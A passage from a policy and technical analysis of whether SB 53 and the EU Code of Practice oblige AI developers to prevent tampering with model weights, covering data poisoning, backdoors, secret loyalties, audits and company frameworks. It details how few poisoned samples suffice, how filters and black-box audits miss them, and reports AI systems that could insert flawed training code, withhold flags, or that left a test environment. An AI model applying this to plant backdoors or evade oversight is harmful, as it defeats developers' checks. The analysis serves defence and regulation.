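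Unfortunately, two training runs with the same inputs often produce slightly different weights, even when nobody has tampered with either run. One reason is that computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Thousands of chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences accumulate over many steps.

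An auditor could ignore differences below a certain limit, but would have to choose that limit, and an attacker might stay under it. Engineers can also force the chips to work in a fixed order, though this can slow training. Banerjee and Aarne consider reproducible training a promising direction that needs more research.

Repeating an entire training run also roughly doubles the computing bill. Repeating a randomly chosen 1% costs far less, but has only a 1% chance of catching interference confined to one short stretch of the run.

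Rerunning the training would not expose the attack in case B, even if the process were perfectly reproducible. The company's records list the poisoned dataset as the training data, so the rerun would produce the same backdoor and the auditor would conclude that the weights were correct. A rerun would also miss the attack in case C, where the executive's request went through the normal process. Reproducing a training run shows only that the weights follow from the recorded data and code, so someone still has to make sure that the data and code are sound.

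The records would be more useful after someone discovered a backdoor. Investigators could look up who added the examples and when, and which other models the company had trained on them.

### Controlling changes to data and code

Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting a dataset after the company has saved it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining it with copies in several locations, regular re-hashing, and a log of every filter or edit the company has applied. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that a stored hash can show whether someone has poisoned a dataset since the hash was made. These measures would defeat an intruder who tried to edit an approved dataset, but they would do nothing about poisoned examples already in it. They also make honest corrections slower. To remove someone's personal information, for instance, the company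 would have to save a new version and retire the old one.

The employee in case B would probably add her examples before the company froze the dataset, so the company also needs to control additions. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring several people to approve each new deployment and changes to datasets and the filters that screen them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for a non-profit task force of security specialists, some of them from AI companies, is stricter. It requires two people to approve critical operations on the most sensitive models, and for operations on weights, at least one of them must hold the highest internal clearance. A company can enforce two-person approval by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone.

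A second approver is useful only if they review a change closely enough to notice a problem. Reading 60,000 training conversations at one minute each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. In practice, the approver would read a sample or rely on an automated filter, and might well miss a few hundred bad examples. Approval works better for training code and reward signals, where a change may be only a few lines long.

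Thiergart and colleagues would allow only software that the company has tested and signed to run on the machines that hold the weights. They would also ban interactive coding there, so an engineer couldn't log in and change a running job. These rules would make it much harder to insert malicious code, but researchers like to try things quickly, so the draft lets them run experiments with less review on separate, confined machines.

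The filters need protection too, because someone who can weaken a filter doesn't have to fool it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing a filter by planting known malicious samples and checking whether it still catches them. They also suggest splitting the work on filters between teams so that no insider understands the whole system, but they acknowledge that this reduces productivity and concentrates power among the few people who still understand all of it. They warn that many of these measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this friction keeps companies from adopting them.

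### How much poison an attacker needs

How well the Code's check of training data works depends partly on how much poisoned data it takes to change a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* provides the best evidence on this.

Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. The rest, all smaller models, received either half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. These were meant to teach the models a simple backdoor that made them produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

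The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

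They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to case B. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem.

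The study's largest model is small by current standards, and gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and the effect slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. So 250 documents would not reliably compromise a commercial model. The more important finding is that adding clean data provides little protection.

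### What a very accurate filter would miss

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to estimate how good a filter would have to be. They imagine a model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in all. They assume that each poisoned document has 1,150 tokens and that the filter removes 99.9% of the poison:

poison that must survive = 250 × 1,150 ≈ 287,000 tokens

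poison needed before filtering = 287,000 ÷ 0.001 = 287 million tokens

share of the training data = 287 million ÷ 100 trillion ≈ 0.00029%

They conclude that even an extremely accurate filter would let through enough poison for the attack to work. If the filter removed 99% of the poison, the attacker would need only 29 million tokens.

The estimate assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested, and that the filter misses documents at random. An attacker who knew what the filter overlooked would need to post far fewer documents. If an attacker posted thousands of similar documents, however, the filter might remove them all. The document length also seems too low, because Souly and colleagues report an average of 1,680 tokens. Their figure raises the total to 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the data, which doesn't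 change the conclusion.

A tiny percentage can still require a lot of work from an attacker. With the filter, the attacker in case E would have to get 250,000 documents into the training data instead of 250. That might stop one person with a few websites, but perhaps not a government that can flood public code repositories.

The calculation also assumes that the filter never removes clean text, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly removed 1% of the clean data, the company would lose a trillion tokens, and only about 0.03% of the removed text would be poison. Staff couldn't investigate everything the filter flagged, so they might never notice the attack.

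The same calculation gives a more encouraging result for case B. If the employee also needs 250 examples to get past a filter that removes 99.9% of them, she would have to add 250,000 conversations, which is hard to hide in a fine-tuning dataset that should contain 60,000. But this holds only if the company filters its post-training data that well and she can't study the filter. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that post-training data gets less rigorous vetting than pre-training data, and they note that insiders can examine the filters and design examples to get past them.

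### Testing a data check on a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested a data check. They mixed the conversations that teach a model to favour a particular politician into a set of ordinary conversations, so that the poisoned ones made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each mixture. Then they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each of 100 random samples from each mixture was, on a scale from 1 to 5.

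| Poisoned share of the data | How often the loyalty appeared when triggered | Poisoned samples among those rated 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poisoned data barely weakened the loyalty, but it made the check less precise. Lamerton and Roger argue that the check still works at the lowest share of poisoned data, because a single flagged sample is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable, but the numbers are very small. The check also missed many poisoned samples. A set of 100 samples from the first mixture would contain about 12 poisoned ones, but only five samples received the top rating.

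These conversations were also relatively easy to recognise, because in them an assistant encourages a user to carry out extreme acts such as political violence. Each model was trained on poisoned examples about 48,000 times, so the experiment doesn't show whether a check would find a few hundred. If 250 of 60,000 conversations were poisoned, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about two times in three. A company that wanted to catch the employee in case B would therefore have to check the whole dataset. The Code doesn't specify whether a sample is enough.

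More complicated behaviour may require more poisoned data, which would help defenders. In the same study, a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger and response worked every time after fewer than 900 training samples. Training the loyalty took the full set of about 60,000 samples, including the refusals. If this holds for larger models, an employee could hide a simple backdoor in a dataset more easily than a flexible loyalty.

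### Poisoned data that looks harmless

Some attacks leave nothing suspicious for a filter to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe research on one such attack, Phantom Transfer. Researchers told an AI judge exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it was meant to produce, but the judge still couldn't pick out the poisoned samples.

In work on "inductive backdoors", a model learned both a trigger and a harmful response by generalising from examples that contained neither. Studies of "subliminal learning" found that a model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the trait. This happens only if both models come from the same base model, but AI companies often train new models on text written by their own models. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model produced each piece of synthetic data. They know of no technique that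 detects any of these attacks.

Thiergart and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about filters in general, calling robust detection of malicious content "an open research problem" and considering the best available defences insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Their draft still requires companies to hold all outside data in a separate area until it passes an automated check, and to have people review at least a sample of what the check flags. Companies must also record which version of the detector screened which data, so they can rescreen it when detectors improve.

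A company can therefore follow the Code's listed measure carefully and still train on poisoned data. This is a reason to read the duty against sabotage as requiring more than a data check, and not to treat every successful attack as proof that the company neglected that duty.

### Auditing the trained model

If the data check fails, the developer can still look for signs of tampering in the model itself. Banerjee and Aarne recommend doing this at every checkpoint, which would also help narrow down when a change occurred. Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works in black-box auditing, where auditors can see only a model's inputs and outputs.

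The experiments used versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the three diluted models. In conversations designed to trigger the loyalty, the three main models acted on it about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 1 in 100 conversations about a different politician.

The auditors used five scripted methods. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the beginning of its answer, wrote the beginning of its private reasoning, removed the usual chat format, or let it also write the user's side of the conversation. They also used Petri, an automated tool in which an AI agent holds many conversations with the model and looks for bad behaviour.

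The researchers varied how much the auditors knew. None of the scripted methods found anything when the auditors knew only that the model might have a hidden objective or a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When they instead knew who the politician was, the most successful method, asking the 7-billion-parameter model direct questions, worked 17% of the time, and many of the methods still found nothing. For the diluted models, no method succeeded more than about 3% of the time.

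Petri did no better until it had both the politician's identity and the trigger. Even then, the results were hard to interpret, because the three main models showed the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits, while the smallest original model, which had not been trained to be loyal, appeared loyal in 70%. A model pressed with extreme requests may comply for reasons unrelated to loyalty.

These results suggest that auditors could easily miss a loyalty like this, but they probably overstate the problem. The diluted models' loyalty showed up in only three of 300 Petri audits, although it appeared in more than half of the conversations designed to trigger it. The loyalty seems to have been so narrow that auditors often had little to find. An attacker would want a loyalty that worked in more situations, which might also give auditors more chances to notice it. The samples were also small, with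 30 responses per scripted test and 20 conversations per Petri test.

An auditor who knew neither the politician nor the trigger could try many combinations, but the number of conversations needed rises quickly. Testing 100 possible beneficiaries with 100 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. Case C is easier in this respect because only a few executives could get approval for a model loyal to themselves, so an auditor could start with their names.

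A developer has its model's weights, so it can also examine the model's internal workings. Banerjee and Aarne write that this can often reveal backdoors that black-box tests miss, though it is expensive for very large models and attackers may learn to evade it. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier research in which simple measurements of a model's internal activity detected planted backdoors. Lamerton and Roger didn't try this on their own models, so it is unclear whether it would reveal a secret loyalty.

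### Integrity in security standards

Developers could use published security standards to decide which of these measures to adopt, but the best-known framework for protecting weights doesn't cover tampering. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the source of the security levels in an earlier draft of the Code, deals "exclusively" with theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND acknowledges that a model's integrity is important but leaves it outside the report's scope. RAND says it focuses on weights instead of training data because developers often collect data from public sources and so have less control over it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods that companies use to build models, but again the concern is that outsiders will learn them.

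RAND does cover alteration in a separate list of security controls, which recommends regularly verifying the integrity of model weights with hashes, checksums and digital signatures. This would help with case A, but while a model is still training, these tools have the limits already described.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its name from RAND's highest security level, but its stated objectives include integrity as well as confidentiality. Its protections also cover the inputs to a model, because attackers could use them to plant a backdoor. It treats poisoned training data as a form of malicious code, subject to the usual rules for scanning and quarantine.

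At least some security specialists now treat screening text from the web as part of their job, even though it may look more like editing than security. This has some bearing on what "cybersecurity practices" means in SB 53, but the draft is only weak evidence of what California's legislators meant, because it came out after they passed the law.

It is also a demanding standard that most developers are unlikely to meet soon. It is meant to stop operations costing up to $1 billion by the most capable governments, and to make that level of security possible by 2028 or 2029. Several of its most distinctive measures are still mainly about theft. For example, it limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would stop someone from copying a huge file but not from altering it. It also postpones measures specific to misaligned AI models, although it classes such models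 as a kind of insider threat.

Europe has a more modest standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which applies to AI in general rather than only to the most advanced models. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists data poisoning among the risks the standard addresses. According to AI News, a company that develops or fine-tunes a model must document where its training data came from. These records would help investigators trace poisoned text after an attack, as in case E, but they wouldn't show whether a document is poisoned.

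In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026 after an executive order changed the government's term for AI, describes a planned series of guidelines. They are meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and cover components such as training data and model weights. The one proposed for AI developers is the most relevant to SB 53 and the Code. However, the only outline NIST has released so far is for predictive AI, such as systems that score loan applications, not the general-purpose models that the two texts cover.

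## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe their practice

No published standard settles how a frontier developer should guard against tampering, so companies choose their own protections and describe them in published frameworks. These frameworks are the best public evidence of how developers interpret SB 53 and the Code, although companies write them with competitors and attackers in mind as well as regulators.

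Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that this would be its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic later described the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, one of the four risks every signatory of the Code must assess, so it may have revised the framework with the Code in mind.

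OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 29, 2026, according to AESOP Academy (2026). The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. OpenAI also keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach to severe risks, which sometimes goes beyond the law. These compliance documents are recent. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) still compared the two companies' voluntary policies with the Code.

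Google has not divided its documents this way. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's website listed version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published on April 17, as the latest. That version doesn't state that it is meant to satisfy SB 53 or the Code. But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that Google doesn't appear to have a separate compliance document, so version 3.1 presumably serves as the compliance document for both.

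### What the companies promise about their weights

The table compares the OpenAI and Google documents with Anthropic's summary of its own framework. The summary is a few paragraphs long and on this subject states only that the framework covers "how we protect model weights", so gaps in Anthropic's column are not evidence of gaps in the framework.

| Question | Anthropic's summary | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
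|---|---|---|---|
| Does it mention modification of weights? | Only protection in general | Not by name, but "integrity" and "compromise" could include it | Yes, alongside exfiltration |
| Does it cover training data, training code or checkpoints? | No details | Training data only | Gives a review of training data as an example, and "model" can mean a checkpoint |
| Does it name insiders? | No details | Yes, employees and contractors | Yes |
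| Does it name executives as a threat? | No details | No | No |
| Does it cover AI models as a threat? | Lists AI sabotage and loss of control as risks | Lists sandboxes for models under insider threats | Covers models that copy themselves elsewhere, and risky internal uses |
| Is it specific or general? | General | General, with some named controls | Security levels tied to capabilities, with example measures |
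| What is redacted? | No details | Nothing marked | Nothing marked |

Google is the only one of the three to use SB 53's phrase. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes security measures "intended to prevent the exfiltration or unauthorized modification of model weights". Google reasons that either could let someone remove a model's safeguards and use its dangerous capabilities. For example, an intruder might retrain a stored checkpoint so that it no longer refuses to help with weapons. Google doesn't mention backdoors or secret loyalties, which could leave those safeguards in place. Its wording is broad enough to cover them, but Google doesn't seem to have had them in mind.

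The glossary may narrow the promise, because it refers to modification "by unauthorized actors". An engineer who is allowed to start training runs is arguably an authorized actor even when she plants a backdoor, and the access test would also treat her as one. But Google also lists measures against insiders, who by definition have some authorization, so it would be odd to read the glossary as excluding all insiders.

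Google recommends Security Level 2+ for models that could greatly help people cause severe harm with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level starts from the second of RAND's five levels and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. The same two threats make up most of the Code's minimum Security Goal. One of Google's example measures is a "review of model training data for signs of tampering", which is almost identical to the only measure the Code lists against sabotage. Another is to process untrusted inputs in a sandbox, which could stop a malicious file from attacking Google's computers but wouldn't stop a model from learning from poisoned text in the file, as in case E.

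Google gives these as examples of what it may do and doesn't commit to doing all of them. The recommended level applies once a model reaches a capability threshold, but Google can decide that a lower level is adequate, for instance because its security matches what other companies give similar models. RAND's levels rank protection against theft, so a higher level doesn't necessarily protect better against tampering.

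OpenAI promises to protect its weights, training data and customer data against intruders, leaks and "compromise", and to maintain their integrity. It doesn't mention modifying weights, but in principle the promise covers unauthorized changes as fully as Google's does. The controls OpenAI lists for weights include encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person. It lists no equivalent controls for datasets.

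OpenAI's list of controls closely follows the headings of the Code's Appendix 4. OpenAI screens its staff, trains them and runs models in sandboxes, which corresponds to three of the Code's four objectives for dealing with insiders. But nothing in the list clearly corresponds to the fourth, reducing the risk of sabotage to model training and use, or to the check of training data that goes with it. OpenAI does monitor for anomalous activity by insiders. This might expose the employee in case B, though adding examples to a dataset is not unusual for someone whose job is to edit datasets.

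OpenAI and Google both recognise the possibility of tampering by an AI model. OpenAI's examples of a dangerous level of autonomy include a model that "can insert subtle flaws or hidden vulnerabilities that survive expert review", but it treats this as an ability to test for and doesn't connect it to the security of training code. Google gives extra scrutiny to high-risk internal uses of its models, such as automating AI research, and mentions monitoring a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) as a possible safeguard. This is closer to the earlier example of an agent slipping extra lines into training code.

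Neither company names executives as a possible threat, although the Code does. OpenAI's approval rule for weights would not stop the executive in case C, who gets all the approvals he needs. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that leading companies' updated frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because they sometimes lacked independent audits and clear decision authority. The post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes Google's governance section for not specifying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

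The OpenAI and Google documents give modest support to the view that cybersecurity includes protecting training data, but neither company states that poisoning the data would count as modifying the weights. OpenAI lists data and weights as separate assets. Google's main examples of protection against modification are access management and hardened interfaces, which fit stored weights better than datasets. Both documents are also consistent with the narrow reading of SB 53, since a developer could accept that reading and protect its data for other reasons.

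### How the wording changed

Before SB 53 and the Code, companies wrote mostly about the theft of model weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) describes the safeguards for Claude Opus 4. The security standard aimed to protect weights "from being illicitly obtained". The six attack routes Anthropic analysed ended with the exfiltration of sensitive data, not with someone altering a model and leaving it in place.

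The standard covered only basic insiders, meaning people without access to systems that process weights. It excluded sophisticated insiders, who have that access or can request it. This would normally exclude engineers who can start training runs, who are among the people best placed to tamper with a model.

Even so, several of Anthropic's controls would have made tampering harder. An employee who needed access to weights had to give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired automatically. Code changes in repositories that held weights and security infrastructure had to carry a cryptographic signature, and some needed extra reviews. The company also verified signatures when it built its software. It presented the code controls mainly as a defence against attackers who corrupt software that a company relies on, but they could also catch an employee who tried to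 insert unauthorized code.

Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes. This saves time, but it gives an AI model some influence over which changes are accepted. A model could help a malicious change get through by deliberately not flagging it.

Other companies also concentrated on theft and access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of 12 companies, 11 of which cover weight security. METR defines this as measures "to prevent model weight access by unauthorized actors" and explains that thieves could misuse a stolen model. None of the company passages METR quotes on weight security mentions modifying weights, although some cover more than the finished file. Amazon encrypts intermediate checkpoints and wants to keep intruders away from a model's guardrails. Magic, an AI coding company, plans to limit access to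 training environments and code. METR added SB 53's weight clause to the December 2025 version of the survey, but METR's definition of weight security still refers only to access.

Google has made the clearest change since then. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), version 3.0, came out on September 22, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Its main passages on security are nearly the same as those in version 3.1, but they mention only exfiltration. By April 2026, Google had added "unauthorized modification" to several of them. The list of changes in version 3.1 includes the higher security level but not the new wording, and the GovAI post on the update doesn't mention the new wording either.

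The timing and the exact phrase suggest that Google took the wording from SB 53, though the framework doesn't explain the change. The revision was also uneven, since Version 3.1's detailed reasons for protecting models that could speed up AI research still refer to exfiltration without mentioning modification. The Code seems to have influenced OpenAI more than SB 53 did, since the company adopted the Code's headings but not the word "modification". New wording is weak evidence of new practice, because a company can add two words to a document without changing its security controls.

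METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might try to meet both SB 53 and the Code of Practice with one document. The August version drew mainly on the Code, and its example for dangerous cyber capabilities included a requirement for security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing weights. In November, METR added provisions based on SB 53.

The November version also helps answer when a model's lifecycle begins, which the Code leaves open. METR quotes European Commission guidelines that date it from the start of the large pre-training run. A company that accepts this can't wait until training is over to add security.

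However, the November summary calls for robust security only if a model is at least as capable as some model that anyone can download. The exemption for less capable models comes from the Code, and SB 53 has no equivalent. A developer that applied the summary's rule to both texts could fail to describe how it protects some models that SB 53 covers. METR warns that the example may not fully comply with the requirements.

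### Anthropic's proposal for a stronger law

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, written mainly for the US federal government. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These incidents would include "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a covered model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, whereas SB 53 counts unauthorized modification only if it results in death or bodily injury.

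The proposal would therefore cover the checkpoint swap in case A, even if engineers discovered it a week before launch. It seems intended to fill a gap in the reporting rules, under which a government might learn of tampering only after an injury, too late to help prevent it. The government could also miss a pattern, such as the same group attacking several developers.

The added adjectives exclude some changes that SB 53's wording might cover. "Deliberate" excludes accidents, such as an engineer overwriting the wrong checkpoint, and "malicious" excludes cases where an engineer skips a required approval to fix behaviour that breaks the model's specification. These limits make sense because, without them or an injury condition, the company might have to report many ordinary mistakes.

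But a company may not know the motive when it discovers a change. Under the proposal, the 15 days can also start when the company learns facts that would give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Suppose engineers find 250 strange examples in a dataset, and the employee who added them says she copied the wrong file. The company could decide that it had no reasonable belief until it had disproved her explanation, which might take months. Exfiltration only has to be unauthorized to count under the proposal, so a company would not need to establish a thief's motives.

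"Malicious" is also hard to apply in case C, because the executive might argue that he wanted an advantage for himself and meant no harm. The word is even harder to apply to an AI agent that alters training code on its own. The proposal keeps SB 53's separate category for models that deceive their developer, which might cover some of these changes.

Anthropic's proposal doesn't define "modification", so it doesn't settle whether poisoning a dataset modifies the weights. Its security provisions, however, would require developers to protect "the full AI development environment" against both insiders and outsiders, and to test these defences with simulated attacks. That environment includes weights, training infrastructure and internal development processes. Training data isn't listed by name, but the process for approving changes to a dataset is surely an internal development process. On the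 natural reading, the company in case B would have to protect that process whether or not poisoning counts as modification.

Anthropic's stated reasons are narrower than its proposed rules. It warns that a model "is not safe if it can be stolen or quietly copied", but doesn't mention poisoning or backdoors in its explanation. A developer worried only about theft would still want to protect training infrastructure, because it contains valuable secrets. The incident definition is therefore better evidence than the infrastructure provision that Anthropic was thinking about tampering. Neither provision is good evidence of what SB 53 means, since a company may propose clearer wording for a duty that it believes already exists.

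Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI also wanted SB 53 to go beyond reporting. According to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026), the company asked legislators to require stronger cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and evaluation. OpenAI had opposed the law before it passed, but changed its position after one of its unreleased models left a testing environment in July and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The request is mainly about what a model might do during development, though the same monitoring could sometimes also reveal what someone had done to the model.

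### Why a missing safeguard may still exist

Companies may have safeguards that their public frameworks don't mention. Anthropic redacted parts of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of its safety goals, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its security standard described only some of more than 100 new controls. OpenAI says its list of security measures is not exhaustive.

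Companies also spread information across several documents. Anthropic published its first Risk Report as a supplement to its models' system cards, and it refers readers to the roadmap for its safeguard plans. Someone who read only its compliance framework could miss protections that Anthropic describes elsewhere.

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Publishing how a data filter works, for instance, would give outsiders the same advantage over it that insiders have. To address this, Anthropic proposed in June that developers describe their security publicly in general terms and give a government agency the details on request.

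An omission in OpenAI's document may also mean different things under the two texts. Under the Code, the document is only a summary, so the full framework could include the missing check of training data. Under SB 53, the document is the framework itself and must describe how OpenAI protects weights from unauthorized modification, so the absence of the word "modification" is harder to explain. Secrecy doesn't explain this well, since OpenAI could state who must approve a change to a dataset or a checkpoint without revealing how its filters work.

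## What regulators can hold a developer to

The narrow and broad readings both assume that SB 53 itself determines what a developer must protect. On a third reading, the developer largely decides this when it writes its framework. The text that AGORA reproduces requires the developer to have a framework that "describes how" it approaches weight security, and then to comply with that framework.

If a developer's framework promises that two people will approve every change to a training dataset, California can enforce that promise whether or not poisoning a dataset counts as modifying weights. A developer that promises only to encrypt its weight files and limit who can open them keeps its promise even if any employee can edit its datasets. Kodama and Chen similarly tell laboratory staff that the commitments in a framework are legally binding.

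Which document contains the promise also matters. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and OpenAI keeps a Preparedness Framework separate from its compliance document. A company could argue that a promise about training data in one of those policies isn't part of the framework SB 53 requires it to follow.

### Letting developers write the rule

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 three weeks before it became law, and praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in the vetoed SB 1047. It argued mainly that, without a law, competition might pressure companies building more powerful models to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, whereas under SB 53 none of them could gain an advantage by withholding information. Anthropic acknowledged that the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, so complying would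 probably take it less new work than a company without those practices.

Tampering shows how technical rules can be premature. In 2025, a legislator might have required developers to hash and sign their weights. Even if every company had complied, the employee in case B could still have poisoned her dataset. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that, in general, regulating early may lock in policies that don't work, but waiting leaves people unprotected. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime.

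Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but objects that it sets no minimum standard. A large company could write, in effect, that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and the law would not stop it. ARI also points out that a company can drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The company must also publish a justification, but it has 30 days after a material change to do so. A developer could therefore stop requiring a second approver and not tell the public for almost a month. The law doesn't specify whether the old commitment binds the company during that time.

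Because there is no minimum, precise promises are also riskier than vague ones. In each row below, nobody at the company notices the poisoned conversations in case B until after training.

| What the framework promises | What the company did | Is there a breach of SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| Two people approve every dataset change | Nobody reviewed her change | Yes, the company broke its own framework |
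| Two people approve every dataset change | A second person approved it without spotting the poison | Probably not |
| "Appropriate" controls protect the weights | Nobody reviewed her change | Hard to prove |
| Nothing about modification | Nobody reviewed her change | Only if the framework itself is defective |

The company in the first row had the best policy on paper and is the easiest to penalise, so a careful lawyer would recommend the wording in the third row.

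An early dispute shows how ambiguity can help a developer. In February, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said that it was complying and that a statement in the model's safety report was there to clarify ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework. State officials would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A company accused of failing to prevent tampering could make a similar argument about the word "appropriate".

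Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said that developers should have to give more detail about their tests and mitigations than it requires, and that regulators should be able to update the rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. But SB 53 doesn't give any state agency an express power to make rules about what frameworks contain. Unless legislators change that, the Attorney General, in deciding whom to sue, and the courts will have to settle what detail is required.

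### A framework that doesn't mention modification

The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". A framework must describe the company's approach to "all of" the ten listed subjects, and the seventh includes securing weights from unauthorized modification. A framework that covered theft of the weights but not modification would probably not comply, because it would leave out part of a required subject.

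Committee staff at the California Assembly wrote that developers must explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. "Whether" suggests that a company may admit to doing little, which is ARI's complaint, but not that it may skip the subject. Courts must also construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, and one of its opening findings calls for "standardized, and objective reporting". Such reporting would be hard to achieve if each company could choose which subjects to cover.

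However, a company can describe how it prevents modification without using the word. In its framework, OpenAI promises to maintain the integrity of its weights and to require more than one person's approval for access to them, and a court would probably accept this as a description of how it protects stored files. If the court also thought that the clause covered training, OpenAI would be in a weaker position, because its framework lists no equivalent controls on who can change a dataset. So even on the third view, the choice between the narrow and broad readings determines how much a developer can leave out of its framework before the document itself breaks the law.

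### Penalties, misleading statements and redactions

A large developer can face a civil penalty for failing to publish or send a compliant document, breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident, or making a prohibited statement. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a bank that lost money to a backdoored model could not seek it. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

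SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But the law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company promised a second approval for dataset changes and skipped it 300 times, a court might find one violation or 300, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $300 million.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements partly makes up for vague frameworks. No frontier developer may make materially false or misleading claims about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban covers statements outside the framework too, so it could apply to a blog post or a voluntary policy.

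An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose the company in case B announces that nobody has tampered with its training data in a way that could cause a catastrophe. The exception would probably apply if the company had checked the data thoroughly and missed the poisoned data. If it had never checked, the announcement would be hard to defend as reasonable, even if its managers sincerely believed it.

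SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law doesn't require them to send that text to the state, so the Attorney General would have to ask for it.

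Under these rules, a company that wants to keep the details of its data filters secret can describe them in its framework and black out the passage, but it must still comply with what the passage says. If it leaves the filters out, it may still use them, but it hasn't promised to. Neither OpenAI's nor Google's framework marks any redactions, so neither contains a hidden promise about tampering.

### How California officials would find out

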